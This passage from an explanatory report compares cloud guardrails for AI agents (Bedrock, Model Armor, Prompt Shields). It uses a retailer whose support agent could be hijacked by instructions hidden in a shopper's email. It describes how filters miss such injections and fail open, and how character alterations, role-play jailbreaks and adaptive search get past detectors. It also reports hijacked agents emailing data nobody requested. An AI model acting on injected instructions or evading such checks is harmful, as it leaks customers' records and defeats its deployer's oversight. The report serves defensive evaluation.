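The third checkpoint has a more serious problem. The code labels tool responses as output, but the settings AWS documents for creating a prompt-attack filter through its API cover only input. If the filter ignores text labelled as output, the checkpoint would screen the shopper's email for insults but miss the hidden instructions. A developer could label tool responses as input instead, and either way should confirm with a harmless test message that the filter runs.

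AWS also lets an administrator require guardrails on every model call in an account. This prevents a team from forgetting to apply them, but it doesn't add the hooks.

### Where Model Armor applies

Model Armor screens prompts and responses for models on Google's cloud or elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data, and malicious links. A filter for child sexual abuse material is always on. For most of the others, the customer sets the confidence level at which Model Armor flags content. Google suggests starting the prompt-injection filter at medium or high confidence to limit false alarms, but says a lower threshold may suit high-stakes uses.

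Google offers several ways to connect Model Armor, and they cover different parts of an agent's run. The table is based on Google Cloud's list of integrations and the separate instructions for each.

| Connection | What Model Armor inspects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call from the customer's program | Whatever the program sends | The program must do any blocking |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, for building agents | Prompts to Gemini models and their responses | Documents and other uploaded files |
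| Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI application for companies | The first prompt and the final response | Every step in between |
| Google's own MCP servers | Tool calls and tool responses | Lists of tools, among other messages |
| Agent Gateway (preview) | Traffic between the agent and its users, tools, models and other agents | Documents, and some types of agent |

If the support agent had only the Gemini Enterprise connection, nothing would check the shopper's email or the reply, the same gap Foundry's defaults leave.

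Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without the earlier conversation. It doesn't decode encoded text or support audio or video. According to Google Cloud, it skips files larger than 4 MB, and its prompt-injection filter screens up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. Most emails to a shop are far shorter, but an agent that reads contracts or long technical manuals could reach the token limit.

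When a text is too long and the filter finds no match, Model Armor reports that it skipped the check, which is a different result from the one for a clean text. The customer's program has to handle that result itself. A program that blocks only confirmed matches will let the oversized text through.

Customers can choose between two Model Armor modes. "Inspect only" logs violations and lets the text continue, much like annotating in Foundry, but it is useful only if the customer has also switched on logging. In "inspect and block" mode, Model Armor returns a verdict and the calling service has to stop the text.

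For companies with many projects, Google offers minimum rules called floor settings. Administrators can set them for the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, the settings can stop teams from creating filter templates weaker than the minimum and, at project level, can apply the filters directly to model traffic.

A project's own settings take precedence over the organisation's when the two conflict, and a project can disable inherited settings altogether, so the minimum is less firm than the name suggests. Changing these settings requires a special administrative role, so an ordinary developer can't do it by accident. The security team still has to check each project, as it would have to check each agent in Foundry.

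Customers can also leave Model Armor in inspect-only mode by mistake. The standard command for connecting floor settings to Agent Platform turns on that mode, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Blocking requires a second command.

According to the same instructions, Agent Platform skips the check and processes the request anyway if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. This behavior, known as failing open, keeps a service running during an outage, and is probably the right choice for a chatbot that recommends shoes. It is riskier for an agent that can email customer records, because a leaked address does more harm than a late reply.

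### Judging text and limiting actions

All these guardrails check content, while a permission policy decides whether an agent may take an action, regardless of the text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security teams should treat the model as untrusted, because hidden instructions can take it over. For example, the model can only request a refund through other software, and AWS wants customers to set limits in that software.

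AgentCore is AWS's set of services for running agents. Its gateway passes requests from an agent to remote tools, and once the customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every request unless a rule allows it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the policy feature's full release to March. Customers can write the rules in Cedar, a language for permissions, or in plain English, which the service translates into Cedar.

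In one of AWS's examples, the rules allow refunds below $500 and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order. If a shopper's email led the model to request a $5,000 refund, the gateway would block the request because it exceeds the limit. The email's wording can't affect this check because the gateway doesn't process the email.

Cedar also always gives the same answer to the same request, which guardrails don't always do. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times, and the guardrail blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts with one sentence can't establish a detection rate, but they show that a blocked message can pass when resent unchanged.

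Permission policies also need a reliable source for the identity they check. AWS's example discount rule takes the customer's status from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. In the retailer's case, the clerk is logged in, so the token doesn't identify the shopper. A rule that the agent may open only the record of the shopper who wrote in would need to get the shopper's identity from another reliable source, such as the ticketing system.

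A cap on how often an agent can take an action is a cruder limit, but easier to set. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that take account of earlier actions in the same session, including one that blocks an action after a set number of uses. With a cap of one record lookup per session, a hijacked agent could still open the wrong record, but it couldn't collect hundreds in a single session.

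AWS can check the rules for logical mistakes, such as a rule that never allows anything because it requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. It can't determine whether $500 is a sensible limit for this retailer, so the deployer remains responsible for the content of the rules.

Google's Agent Gateway applies permissions according to the agent's identity. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, customers can allow or deny particular tools and distinguish read-only tools from those that change data. By default, the gateway blocks tools that the customer hasn't registered or authorised. Model Armor is an optional addition. The retailer could let its agent read order records but not change them, and this limit would hold even if Model Armor missed every hidden instruction.

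Permissions can't entirely replace content checks. The support agent needs to send email, so a policy must allow it. If a hijacked agent emails the right shopper but includes another shopper's address, a rule about recipients will allow the message, while a check for personal information might catch it.

### Content checks at the gateways

On 17 June 2026, AWS combined its content checks with its permission policies. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), AWS announced that guardrails could inspect the input of every call through the AgentCore gateway and the output of every authorised action. The checks cover tool calls and responses without hooks in the agent's code. The feature was available in five AWS regions.

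The customer still decides what the guardrail inspects. In Jinno's test, each rule had to specify the field to check, the type of content to look for and the score at which to refuse. If the customer specifies the wrong field, the guardrail checks the wrong text. Jinno recommends running the rules in log-only mode first to see what scores real traffic produces.

Jinno also found that output checks worked on complete responses, but the gateway refused everything when the agent streamed its answer. In another test, one rule covered two AI models from different suppliers, and the gateway refused even harmless requests to one of them because it couldn't evaluate the guardrail. Writing a separate rule for each model solved the problem. The gateway blocked requests in this case, whereas Google's Agent Platform lets them through when Model Armor has an error. But this was a configuration fault,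 not an outage, so it doesn't prove how the gateway would behave if the guardrail service went down.

Google's Agent Gateway can send both an agent's tool requests and the tool's responses to Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, this works for tools connected through MCP, the route missing from Microsoft's list of supported tools in April. If the retailer connected its mail program that way, Model Armor would inspect the text of the shopper's email and of the agent's reply. It wouldn't inspect an attached PDF unless the retailer submitted it through a direct call. On the user's side of the gateway, Model Armor checks only agents built with Google's development kit.

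Customers of Google's own MCP servers can use floor settings to check tool calls and responses, but Google Cloud does not inspect the lists of available tools. These lists contain the descriptions a model uses to learn what each tool does. Bedrock's Converse guardrail also skips the equivalent text. The risk is smaller when Google runs the server than when an unknown company does.

A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. In the sample code for AWS's three checkpoints, the web search and the customer lookup are functions inside the agent's own program, so their calls and results don't have to pass through a gateway. A retailer that builds its tools this way still needs the hooks or has to move the tools behind the gateway.

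## Three cloud platforms tested on the same prompts

A guardrail can inspect the right text and still miss the attack in it. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes a test that measured how often this happens by sending attacks to three large cloud platforms, identified as Platform 1, Platform 2 and Platform 3. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finished the work before 10 March 2025.

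### 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks

Unit 42 ran the same language model on every platform, turned on all the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks, and chose the strictest setting for each. That setting is commonly labeled "Low", meaning low tolerance of risk. Microsoft's overview of Foundry describes this convention backwards.

The 1,000 harmless prompts came from public collections of photography descriptions, encyclopaedia questions, maths problems and Python code. Some contained alarming terms, such as "kill switch", in an innocent context. The 123 malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. Unit 42 started with 300 and kept those that human evaluators had already judged successful.

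| Harmless prompts (1,000) | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocked by input filter | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Answer blocked by output filter | 0 | 2 (0.2%) | 0 |

| Jailbreaks (123) | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocked by input filter | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (93%) |
| Answer blocked by output filter | 2 (1.6%) | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |

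Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but that difference is not evidence that it detects them better. A 95 percent Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true detection rate, accounting for the small sample. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guardrails and general-purpose models, uses the same method. Platform 2's true rate could lie between 85 and 95 percent, and Platform 3's between 87 and 96 percent. Platform 1's interval is clearly lower, at 44 to 61 percent.

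Platform 3 raised 131 false alarms and Platform 2 raised six, but the size of this difference depends on the prompts. Of Platform 3's false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews, while all of Platform 2's were code reviews. A retailer whose customers write about parcels might see far fewer false alarms on Platform 3, and a tutoring company might see more.

Unit 42's published figures contain two inconsistencies, neither of which changes the ranking of the platforms. Unit 42 reports 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed on Platform 1, which leaves seven unaccounted for, and it gives Platform 3's false alarm rate as both 13.1 and 14.0 percent.

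### Why the output filters blocked so little

An output filter could catch a jailbreak only if the prompt got past the input filter and the model gave a harmful answer. On Platform 3, only nine jailbreaks got past the input filter, and none of them produced a harmful answer. The output filter therefore had nothing harmful to catch, so its zero in the table is not evidence that it performs poorly.

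To test the output filters separately, Unit 42 switched off the input filters and ran the 123 jailbreaks again. All three platforms used the same model, so on each one it refused 109 prompts and gave harmful answers to the other 14. The output filters blocked nine of these answers on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and eight on Platform 3, letting through five, one and six. With only 14 answers, each miss lowers the detection rate by about seven percentage points.

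All 123 jailbreaks had worked before, but only 14 worked on this model, so Platform 1's 53 percent does not mean that nearly half of attacks succeed there. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, distinguishes two measures. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that get past both the guardrail and the model. With only its input filter on, Platform 1 had a pass-guardrail rate above 40 percent, but the model gave harmful answers to only five of the 123 jailbreaks, an attack success rate of 4 percent. The model gave no harmful answers on the other two platforms.

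Even the weakest input filter cut the harmful answers from 14 to five. The model itself still did most of the blocking, and the retailer can't rely on that. Models are trained to refuse requests for things like hacking tools, but an instruction to email an order history to a new address looks like normal work for a support agent, so the model has to detect that it came from the wrong person.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 inputs

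Malicious prompts made up 11 percent of Unit 42's test. A real mailbox probably holds a much smaller share, and that changes what an alarm means. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real:

precision = (attack share × detection rate) ÷ (attack share × detection rate + harmless share × false positive rate)

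We can return to the retailer's mailbox, which receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them malicious, and assume that each platform's input filter performs as it did in the test.

| | Attacks caught (of 10) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 9,990) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 5.3 | 10 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 9.1 | 60 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 9.3 | 1,309 | 0.7% |

In the test itself, 95 percent of Platform 2's alarms were real. Nothing about the filter has changed here except the mail it receives.

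If an employee needs a minute to read each blocked message, Platform 1 creates about 15 minutes of work a day, Platform 2 a little over an hour and Platform 3 about 22 hours. Platform 2 looks like the best trade-off for an agent that can send email, because it stops about four more attacks a day than Platform 1 and adds only about an hour of reading for the retailer.

Platform 1's figure is less certain than it looks because it is based on one false alarm in 1,000 prompts. The Wilson interval for the true rate is about 0.02 to 0.6 percent, or two to 56 false alarms a day.

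Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem in research on detectors that use records of tool calls to identify hijacked agents. Across eleven published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples in test sets that also included normal ones. One of the team's own detectors scored respectably on a standard measure but would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one if attackers hijacked 2 percent of sessions.

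### Ten attempts by one attacker

An attacker can also try more than once. If a guardrail catches 91 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches ten different attempts in a row is 0.91 to the tenth power, or 39 percent, which leaves the attacker a 61 percent chance of getting at least one through. At Platform 1's 53 percent catch rate, at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed.

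But the attempts are not independent, because the prompts a filter misses tend to be similar. Role-play prompts made up 42 of the 51 jailbreaks that Platform 1 missed, ten of Platform 2's 11 and seven of Platform 3's nine. An attacker who happens to use a style the filter misses may therefore succeed nearly every time, even if another attacker fails ten times with a style it detects.

At the extreme, 9 percent of attackers would always get through and the rest never would, so the chance of success would still be 9 percent after ten attempts. For attackers who don't learn from their failures, the true figure lies between 9 and 61 percent. Attackers who adjust each attempt to what the filter has just blocked could do better. A stranger writing to the retailer's mailbox can learn less than a user at a chat window, because the stranger may never see whether the filter reacted.

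Related prompts also make a test look larger than it is. Waibl and colleagues used one collection with thousands of jailbreaks built from ten harmful requests. They estimated a design effect of about 53, meaning that 53 of those prompts provided about as much information as one independent prompt.

### The clerk's prompt and the stranger's email

Unit 42 tested only single messages from a user to a chatbot, with no tools, multi-turn conversations, or instructions hidden in emails or web pages. For the retailer, the results are relevant to screening the clerk's request. They don't give a detection rate for the shopper's message, where a stranger's attack would arrive, and a Bedrock or Model Armor customer may not have any filter running on that message.

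The missing names are a bigger drawback for buyers. Unit 42 withheld them to avoid bias, but a retailer can't choose Platform 2 without knowing which company sells it, and outsiders can't check whether Platform 1 has improved since March 2025. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in finding gaps in the providers' built-in protection, because it sells its own products for protecting AI systems. The article recommends those products at the beginning and the end, but the comparison did not include any of them.

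### Named products, conflicting rankings

Wavestone, a consultancy, names the products in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, which compares Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and Model Armor with several other guardrails, all at their default settings. About a third of the prompts were malicious. All three cloud products scored above 80 percent on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. Bedrock blocked the largest share of malicious prompts, and Azure never blocked a legitimate one. In a second test, which used an automated attack tool, each of the three stopped between 95 and 97 percent of attacks.

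Sendín (2026) got a very different result in *Inside AI Guardrails*, written for ML6, an AI services company. Sendín's team sent about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37 percent of them harmful, to products from AWS, Microsoft, Google and Cisco at default or near-default settings. This time AWS's Bedrock caught the fewest attacks. AWS wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of harmless prompts, Azure 10.9 percent and Google 15.5 percent. Cisco's product had the best F1 score, and Sendín's biography mentions collaborations with Cisco.

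A third comparison comes from Highflame, a company with its own detector. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the three clouds' filters on single prompts from JailbreakBench, then on 210 jailbreaks, each spread over several turns, mixed with 800 harmless conversations. Highflame's detector came first in both tests.

| Detection rate | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
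| Wavestone, automated attacks | 95–97% | 95–97% | 95–97% |
| Sendín, Dutch prompts | 33% | 64% | 85% |
| Albrethsen and colleagues, single prompts | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Albrethsen and colleagues, several turns | 40% | 11% | 54% |

Microsoft's zero is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's results, in which every platform caught at least half of the prompts drawn from the same benchmark. The choice of filters probably explains much of the difference. Unit 42 turned on every filter, including those for harmful content, while Albrethsen and colleagues list only Azure's Prompt Shield and AWS's prompt-attack filter, which look for attempts to manipulate the model. If many of their prompts were plain requests for something harmful, they contained nothing those filters were designed to detect. The zero therefore does not mean that Azure catches no jailbreaks.

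The low scores on longer conversations are more worrying. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute them to filters that judge each message alone, as Model Armor does, and so miss harmful requests spread over several messages. Bedrock's 40 percent also came with many false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly 19 percent of the harmless conversations, compared with about 8 percent for Google and 2 percent for Microsoft.

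Researchers without a product to sell have published less about the cloud guardrails. Waibl and colleagues included one of them, the text classifier in Azure AI Content Safety, in their 2026 benchmark. They work at Graz University of Technology, a mentoring programme for AI safety research and the French non-profit CeSIA. The classifier caught 52.9 percent of 1,100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of 300 harmless ones. The best system in the benchmark, an open model called Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9 percent with no false alarms.

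That comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. The benchmark has eleven categories of harm, including cyberattacks, privacy and weapons of mass destruction, but Azure's standard classifiers cover only four, so many of the misses may be requests they were not designed to catch. Waibl and colleagues also ran Azure only once because of a usage quota, and call the result indicative. Such quotas are one reason outsiders struggle to repeat tests of commercial guardrails. The benchmark contains no agents, and the team did not test Prompt Shields.

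### Why the scores cannot go into one ranking

A detection rate depends on both the guardrail and the test set, and the test set can matter more, so averaging these tests is not a reliable way to pick the best guardrail.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen openly available detectors of prompt injection, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using tools. Across all fifteen, a detector's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on the other.

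Liu traced the difference to training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so the test material was familiar. Its training data also included most of the attacks from a third benchmark, but as short prompts. When the same attacks appeared inside longer tool responses, PIGuard did no better on them than on attacks absent from that data. The cloud providers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to run this check on their products. JailbreakBench is public, so any of the three providers could have trained its guardrails on the prompts Unit 42 used.

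Testing a detector on whole datasets kept out of its training helps guard against misleadingly high scores. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with a pool of 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. Many of those datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier trained on them could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Testers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Waibl and colleagues label prompts by what they request, so a request for a cake recipe is harmless even if it is worded like a jailbreak. Under that rule, the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 81.9 percent of harmless prompts. A bank might want to block every prompt worded like a jailbreak, and if it labeled them all as attacks, many of those false alarms would count as correct detections.

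Results also depend on the threshold at which a detector flags an input. In *PromptShield* (2025), the detector PromptGuard caught 22.8 percent of attacks at its standard threshold while blocking about 3 percent of harmless inputs. Adjusting the threshold to lower false alarms to 1 percent also lowered detection to 12.8 percent. At the same 1 percent limit, *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports detection rates between 0.9 and 12.5 percent for several methods on a mixed test set. Comparing products is harder still when their scales differ. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert Azure's severity scores (0 to 7) and Model Armor's levels (0 to 3) to a common scale.

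### Measuring a guardrail on the retailer's own mail

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by testing on the text its own agent handles. The false positive rate is easier to measure than the false negative rate. The retailer runs the guardrail in a mode that records matches without blocking them, if the product has one, and has someone read what it flags. Nearly all the mail is harmless, so a day's traffic gives a good estimate.

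Small samples can mislead here too. Waibl and colleagues point out that a filter with no false alarms in 300 prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3 percent, which would mean 130 wrongly blocked messages a day for this retailer. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the retailer would need about 3,800 harmless messages without a false alarm, which is less than half of the 10,000 inputs it receives each day.

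The test has to include tool responses in the form the agent receives them, because a filter that works well on ordinary prose may work less well on database records. One detector in Liu's study flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary business emails but 66.9 percent of the harmless tool responses in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline. PIGuard gave its maximum attack score to a message saying that a password had been updated. False positive rates carried over fairly well between the two agent benchmarks, so a published false positive rate on tool responses is more useful to a buyer than a published detection rate.

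The retailer should count interrupted jobs as well as flagged texts, because one parcel request can involve eight inspections. If each inspection has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, nearly 8 percent of harmless requests will trigger at least one false alarm. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tool responses and would have interrupted 59.8 percent of the tasks.

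Measuring the detection rate takes more work because real attacks are rare. If Platform 2 misses one attack a day, reading 1,000 unflagged messages chosen at random gives the retailer only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. So the retailer has to plant known attacks in copies of its own emails and run them on a test system with no real customers.

Liu's method for this needs no language model. A program repeats the tool calls that solve a task, first with clean data and then with an attack placed in it. Any tool response that differs between the two runs contains the attack. The retailer can send both versions to the guardrail and count the misses and false alarms. It should set the threshold on one batch and report results on another, because the guardrail will look more accurate than it is on the batch used to choose the threshold. About 120 unrelated attacks would be enough to estimate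 a detection rate near 90 percent to within roughly five percentage points.

The retailer can then run the complete agent on the same planted attacks to measure the attack success rate, which shows what the model stops when the guardrail misses an attack. Even a careful test replays fixed attacks, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who targets a specific detector would lower them. The retailer also needs to repeat the test regularly, since AWS, for one, updates its guardrail models without asking customers.

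Privacy rules may prevent staff at some companies from reading customers' messages at all. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested a substitute for human review at Microsoft. They gave a second model examples of right and wrong guardrail decisions from public datasets, then asked it to judge decisions on a dataset it had not seen. One guardrail was right 58 percent of the time, and the second model correctly judged whether its decisions were right or wrong in 84 percent of cases.

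With a stronger guardrail, the gain was smaller, and the best method helped on only six of 13 datasets. Faulkner and colleagues used open guardrails as stand-ins for commercial ones and concluded that the approach is not a universally reliable monitor. A retailer that can't read its customers' mail could still use the approach to find where the guardrail is probably failing, then write its own test messages to check.

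## Azure Prompt Shields under deliberate evasion

Most comparisons of the three clouds' guardrails replay attacks from a fixed list, but a real attacker can reword a blocked message and try again. At least two research teams have tested Prompt Shields, Microsoft's check for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, against deliberate evasion. One team came mostly from a company that sells security testing, and Microsoft's own researchers led the other.

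### Altered jailbreaks and injections

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested Prompt Shields and five openly available detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Two of the five came from Protect AI and one each from Meta, Nvidia and Vijil. They altered the texts by changing characters or words, and counted an attack as a success if the detector classed the altered text as harmless.

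After character changes, Prompt Shields missed 71.98 percent of the injections and 60.15 percent of the jailbreaks. After word changes, it missed 62.91 percent of the injections and 12.98 percent of the jailbreaks. Each figure is an average over several methods of alteration. An attacker needs only one that works, so the averages may understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

But Prompt Shields had already missed eight of the 78 jailbreaks before anyone altered them, a detection rate of 89.74 percent according to the study's appendix. The rates after alteration probably include those eight, because the team counted any altered text that passed as a success, even if the original had also passed. The separate results behind the 12.98 percent support this reading, since they are all fractions of the full 78. If so, word changes raised the number of missed jailbreaks only from eight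 to about ten, while character changes raised it to about 47.

The baseline for injections is less clear. The team started with 650 malicious texts and removed the jailbreaks, leaving 476 injections. The appendix reports that Prompt Shields detected 58.92 percent of the injections, but that figure matches 383 out of 650 and no whole number out of 476, so it apparently describes the larger set. Depending on how many of the removed jailbreaks it had detected, Prompt Shields could have missed anywhere from 20 to 56 percent of the 476 injections before any words were changed. The word changes may therefore have raised the miss rate by as little as seven percentage points or as much as 43.

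The table shows the share of injections that each detector missed. The figures for unaltered injections come from the larger set. Nvidia's detector handles only jailbreaks.

| Detector | Unaltered | After character changes | After word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
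| Vijil | 0.9% | 88% | 15% |

Meta's Prompt Guard missed one of the 650 unaltered texts but about 70 percent after character changes, a drop that a buyer could not have predicted from the baseline result. The baseline result is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the test contained no harmless texts and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Liu later found that the first version of Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 31.9 percent of the harmless tool responses in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

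### From a missed text to a sent email

These rates don't measure harm, because a missed text can hurt the retailer only if the agent reads it, the model interprets it correctly and follows it, and the resulting tool call contains the right details. Altering a text to evade the classifier may also stop the model from interpreting it correctly. Hackett and colleagues checked that their altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement.

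*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant by sending it a message. The user asked the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent mail. To win, the attacker's message had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past the defences, and make the assistant send an email the user hadn't requested, to the right address and with the right content. Participants knew which defences they faced, including Prompt Shields.

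The main phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The defences failed to detect roughly 180,000 of the emails that the assistant retrieved, but only 7,200 of those made the assistant use the mail tool, and about 3,000, less than 1 percent of all submissions, got every detail right. Under Hackett and colleagues' definition of success, the attackers' success rate would have been about 50 percent.

About 19 percent of the emails that the defences detected triggered the mail tool, compared with 4 percent of those they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which wording that hides an attack from a detector also makes the model less likely to act on it. A guardrail can therefore provide some protection even against attackers who evade it, by pushing them towards weaker attacks.

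Still, 3,000 completed attacks is a lot, and the retailer cares about whether one persistent attacker eventually succeeds. In one of the contest's four scenarios, the attacker had to make the assistant email out a profit forecast from another message, which is close to stealing a shopper's record. When the assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried this against Prompt Shields succeeded.

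### What Microsoft repaired

Mindgard, the company behind the first study, grew out of Lancaster University and employs four of the five authors. It sells automated security testing, so it benefits when customers doubt their guardrails. That is a reason to read the study's definitions closely, though Microsoft's own contest also exposed serious weaknesses in Prompt Shields.

Mindgard reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 June 2024 and published it later that month, according to its *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024). According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, Microsoft rated the issue as moderate, said that fixes would come in future updates, and had deployed "stronger mitigations" by October. Mindgard gives no detection rates for the service after those mitigations. Hackett and colleagues completed their disclosures to all the vendors in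 April 2025 but don't date their Azure tests, so their rates could be from before or after Microsoft's changes. Customers would have to test the service again to find out whether the mitigations worked.

The contest is better evidence of what an update can achieve, because Microsoft replaced Prompt Shields with a newer version for a second phase in March and April 2025. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran both versions on the attacks that had triggered the mail tool.

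| Share of working attacks detected | Main-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| A general language model asked to spot attacks | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The newer version caught six or seven percentage points more of the attacks in each set than the older version did. But it caught a smaller share of the new attacks than the older version had caught of the old ones, so the attacks had improved more than the classifier had. The second phase also blocked close copies of earlier attacks, which forced participants to invent new ones. Real attackers face the same pressure whenever a provider updates its classifier.

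The thresholds for these tests were set so that Prompt Shields flagged none of the harmless emails in the contest's sample. A deployer that tolerated some false alarms might catch more attacks. But those harmless emails were synthetic, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that changing the threshold would not fully solve the classifier's problem. Genuine work email is full of instructions, and many of the successful attacks read like a colleague asking for a favour, so a classifier that judges only the wording has little basis for telling them apart.

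They suggest checking instead who an instruction is addressed to and whether the proposed action fits the user's request. Foundry's task adherence check applies the second idea, so it may help the retailer more than a stricter Prompt Shields threshold would.

These figures are more than a year and a half old, and Microsoft has kept changing the product. At its Build conference in 2025, it announced spotlighting as an addition to Prompt Shields. Buyers can learn little about the current version from recent research on detectors. Studies by Liu and by Faulkner and colleagues, both from October 2026, tested open models but not Prompt Shields. Sendín's Dutch test from the same year included Microsoft's filters but used a fixed set of prompts.

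### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Defences from developers other than Microsoft share this weakness. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich.

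Four of the 12 defences were filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor was the only proprietary one, and the team did not test Prompt Shields or Bedrock Guardrails. Commercial rivalry is unlikely to explain Model Armor's poor result, since several of the researchers worked for Google's AI laboratory.

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters on simulated agents from AgentDojo, with attacks hidden in the material that the agents' tools returned. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. This definition is much stricter than the one Hackett and colleagues used, which makes the results more relevant to the retailer. The team first replayed a standard attack from the benchmark, then ran an automated search that used the system's responses to improve its next attempt, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

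In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the model alone and the second is for the same model behind Model Armor.

| Model | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 28% | 100% / 90% | 74% / 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 0% | 75% / 56% | 72% / 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 33% | 100% / 82% | 57% / 51% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 4% | 96% / 82% | 73% / 58% |

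A company that tested GPT-5 Mini with only the fixed attack would have seen no attack succeed and might have credited Model Armor, although the model had resisted every attempt without it. Against the adaptive attacker, the protected agent failed in more than half of the scenarios.

Model Armor reduced the adaptive attacker's success by between a tenth and a quarter. Successful attacks also took more attempts to find, with the median for Gemini rising from 13 to 22. However, the protected agents completed between 6 and 15 percentage points fewer of their ordinary tasks, a loss large enough that a support desk handling parcel enquiries would probably switch the filter off.

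PIGuard looked better in both tests. With Gemini, it cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30 percent to zero and the adaptive attack's from 100 to 71 percent. But the agent finished only 39 percent of its harmless tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 percent without it. This result agrees with Liu's finding that PIGuard would interrupt most AgentDojo tasks, and it suggests that part of PIGuard's apparent strength comes from blocking so much.

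As a group, human attackers were more effective than automated search. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Only one of the three people who attempted all 29 beat the search individually, so some of the human advantage came from having many people try. Real services also face many attackers, though few face that many skilled ones working on the same agent.

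### Why a fixed list overstates protection

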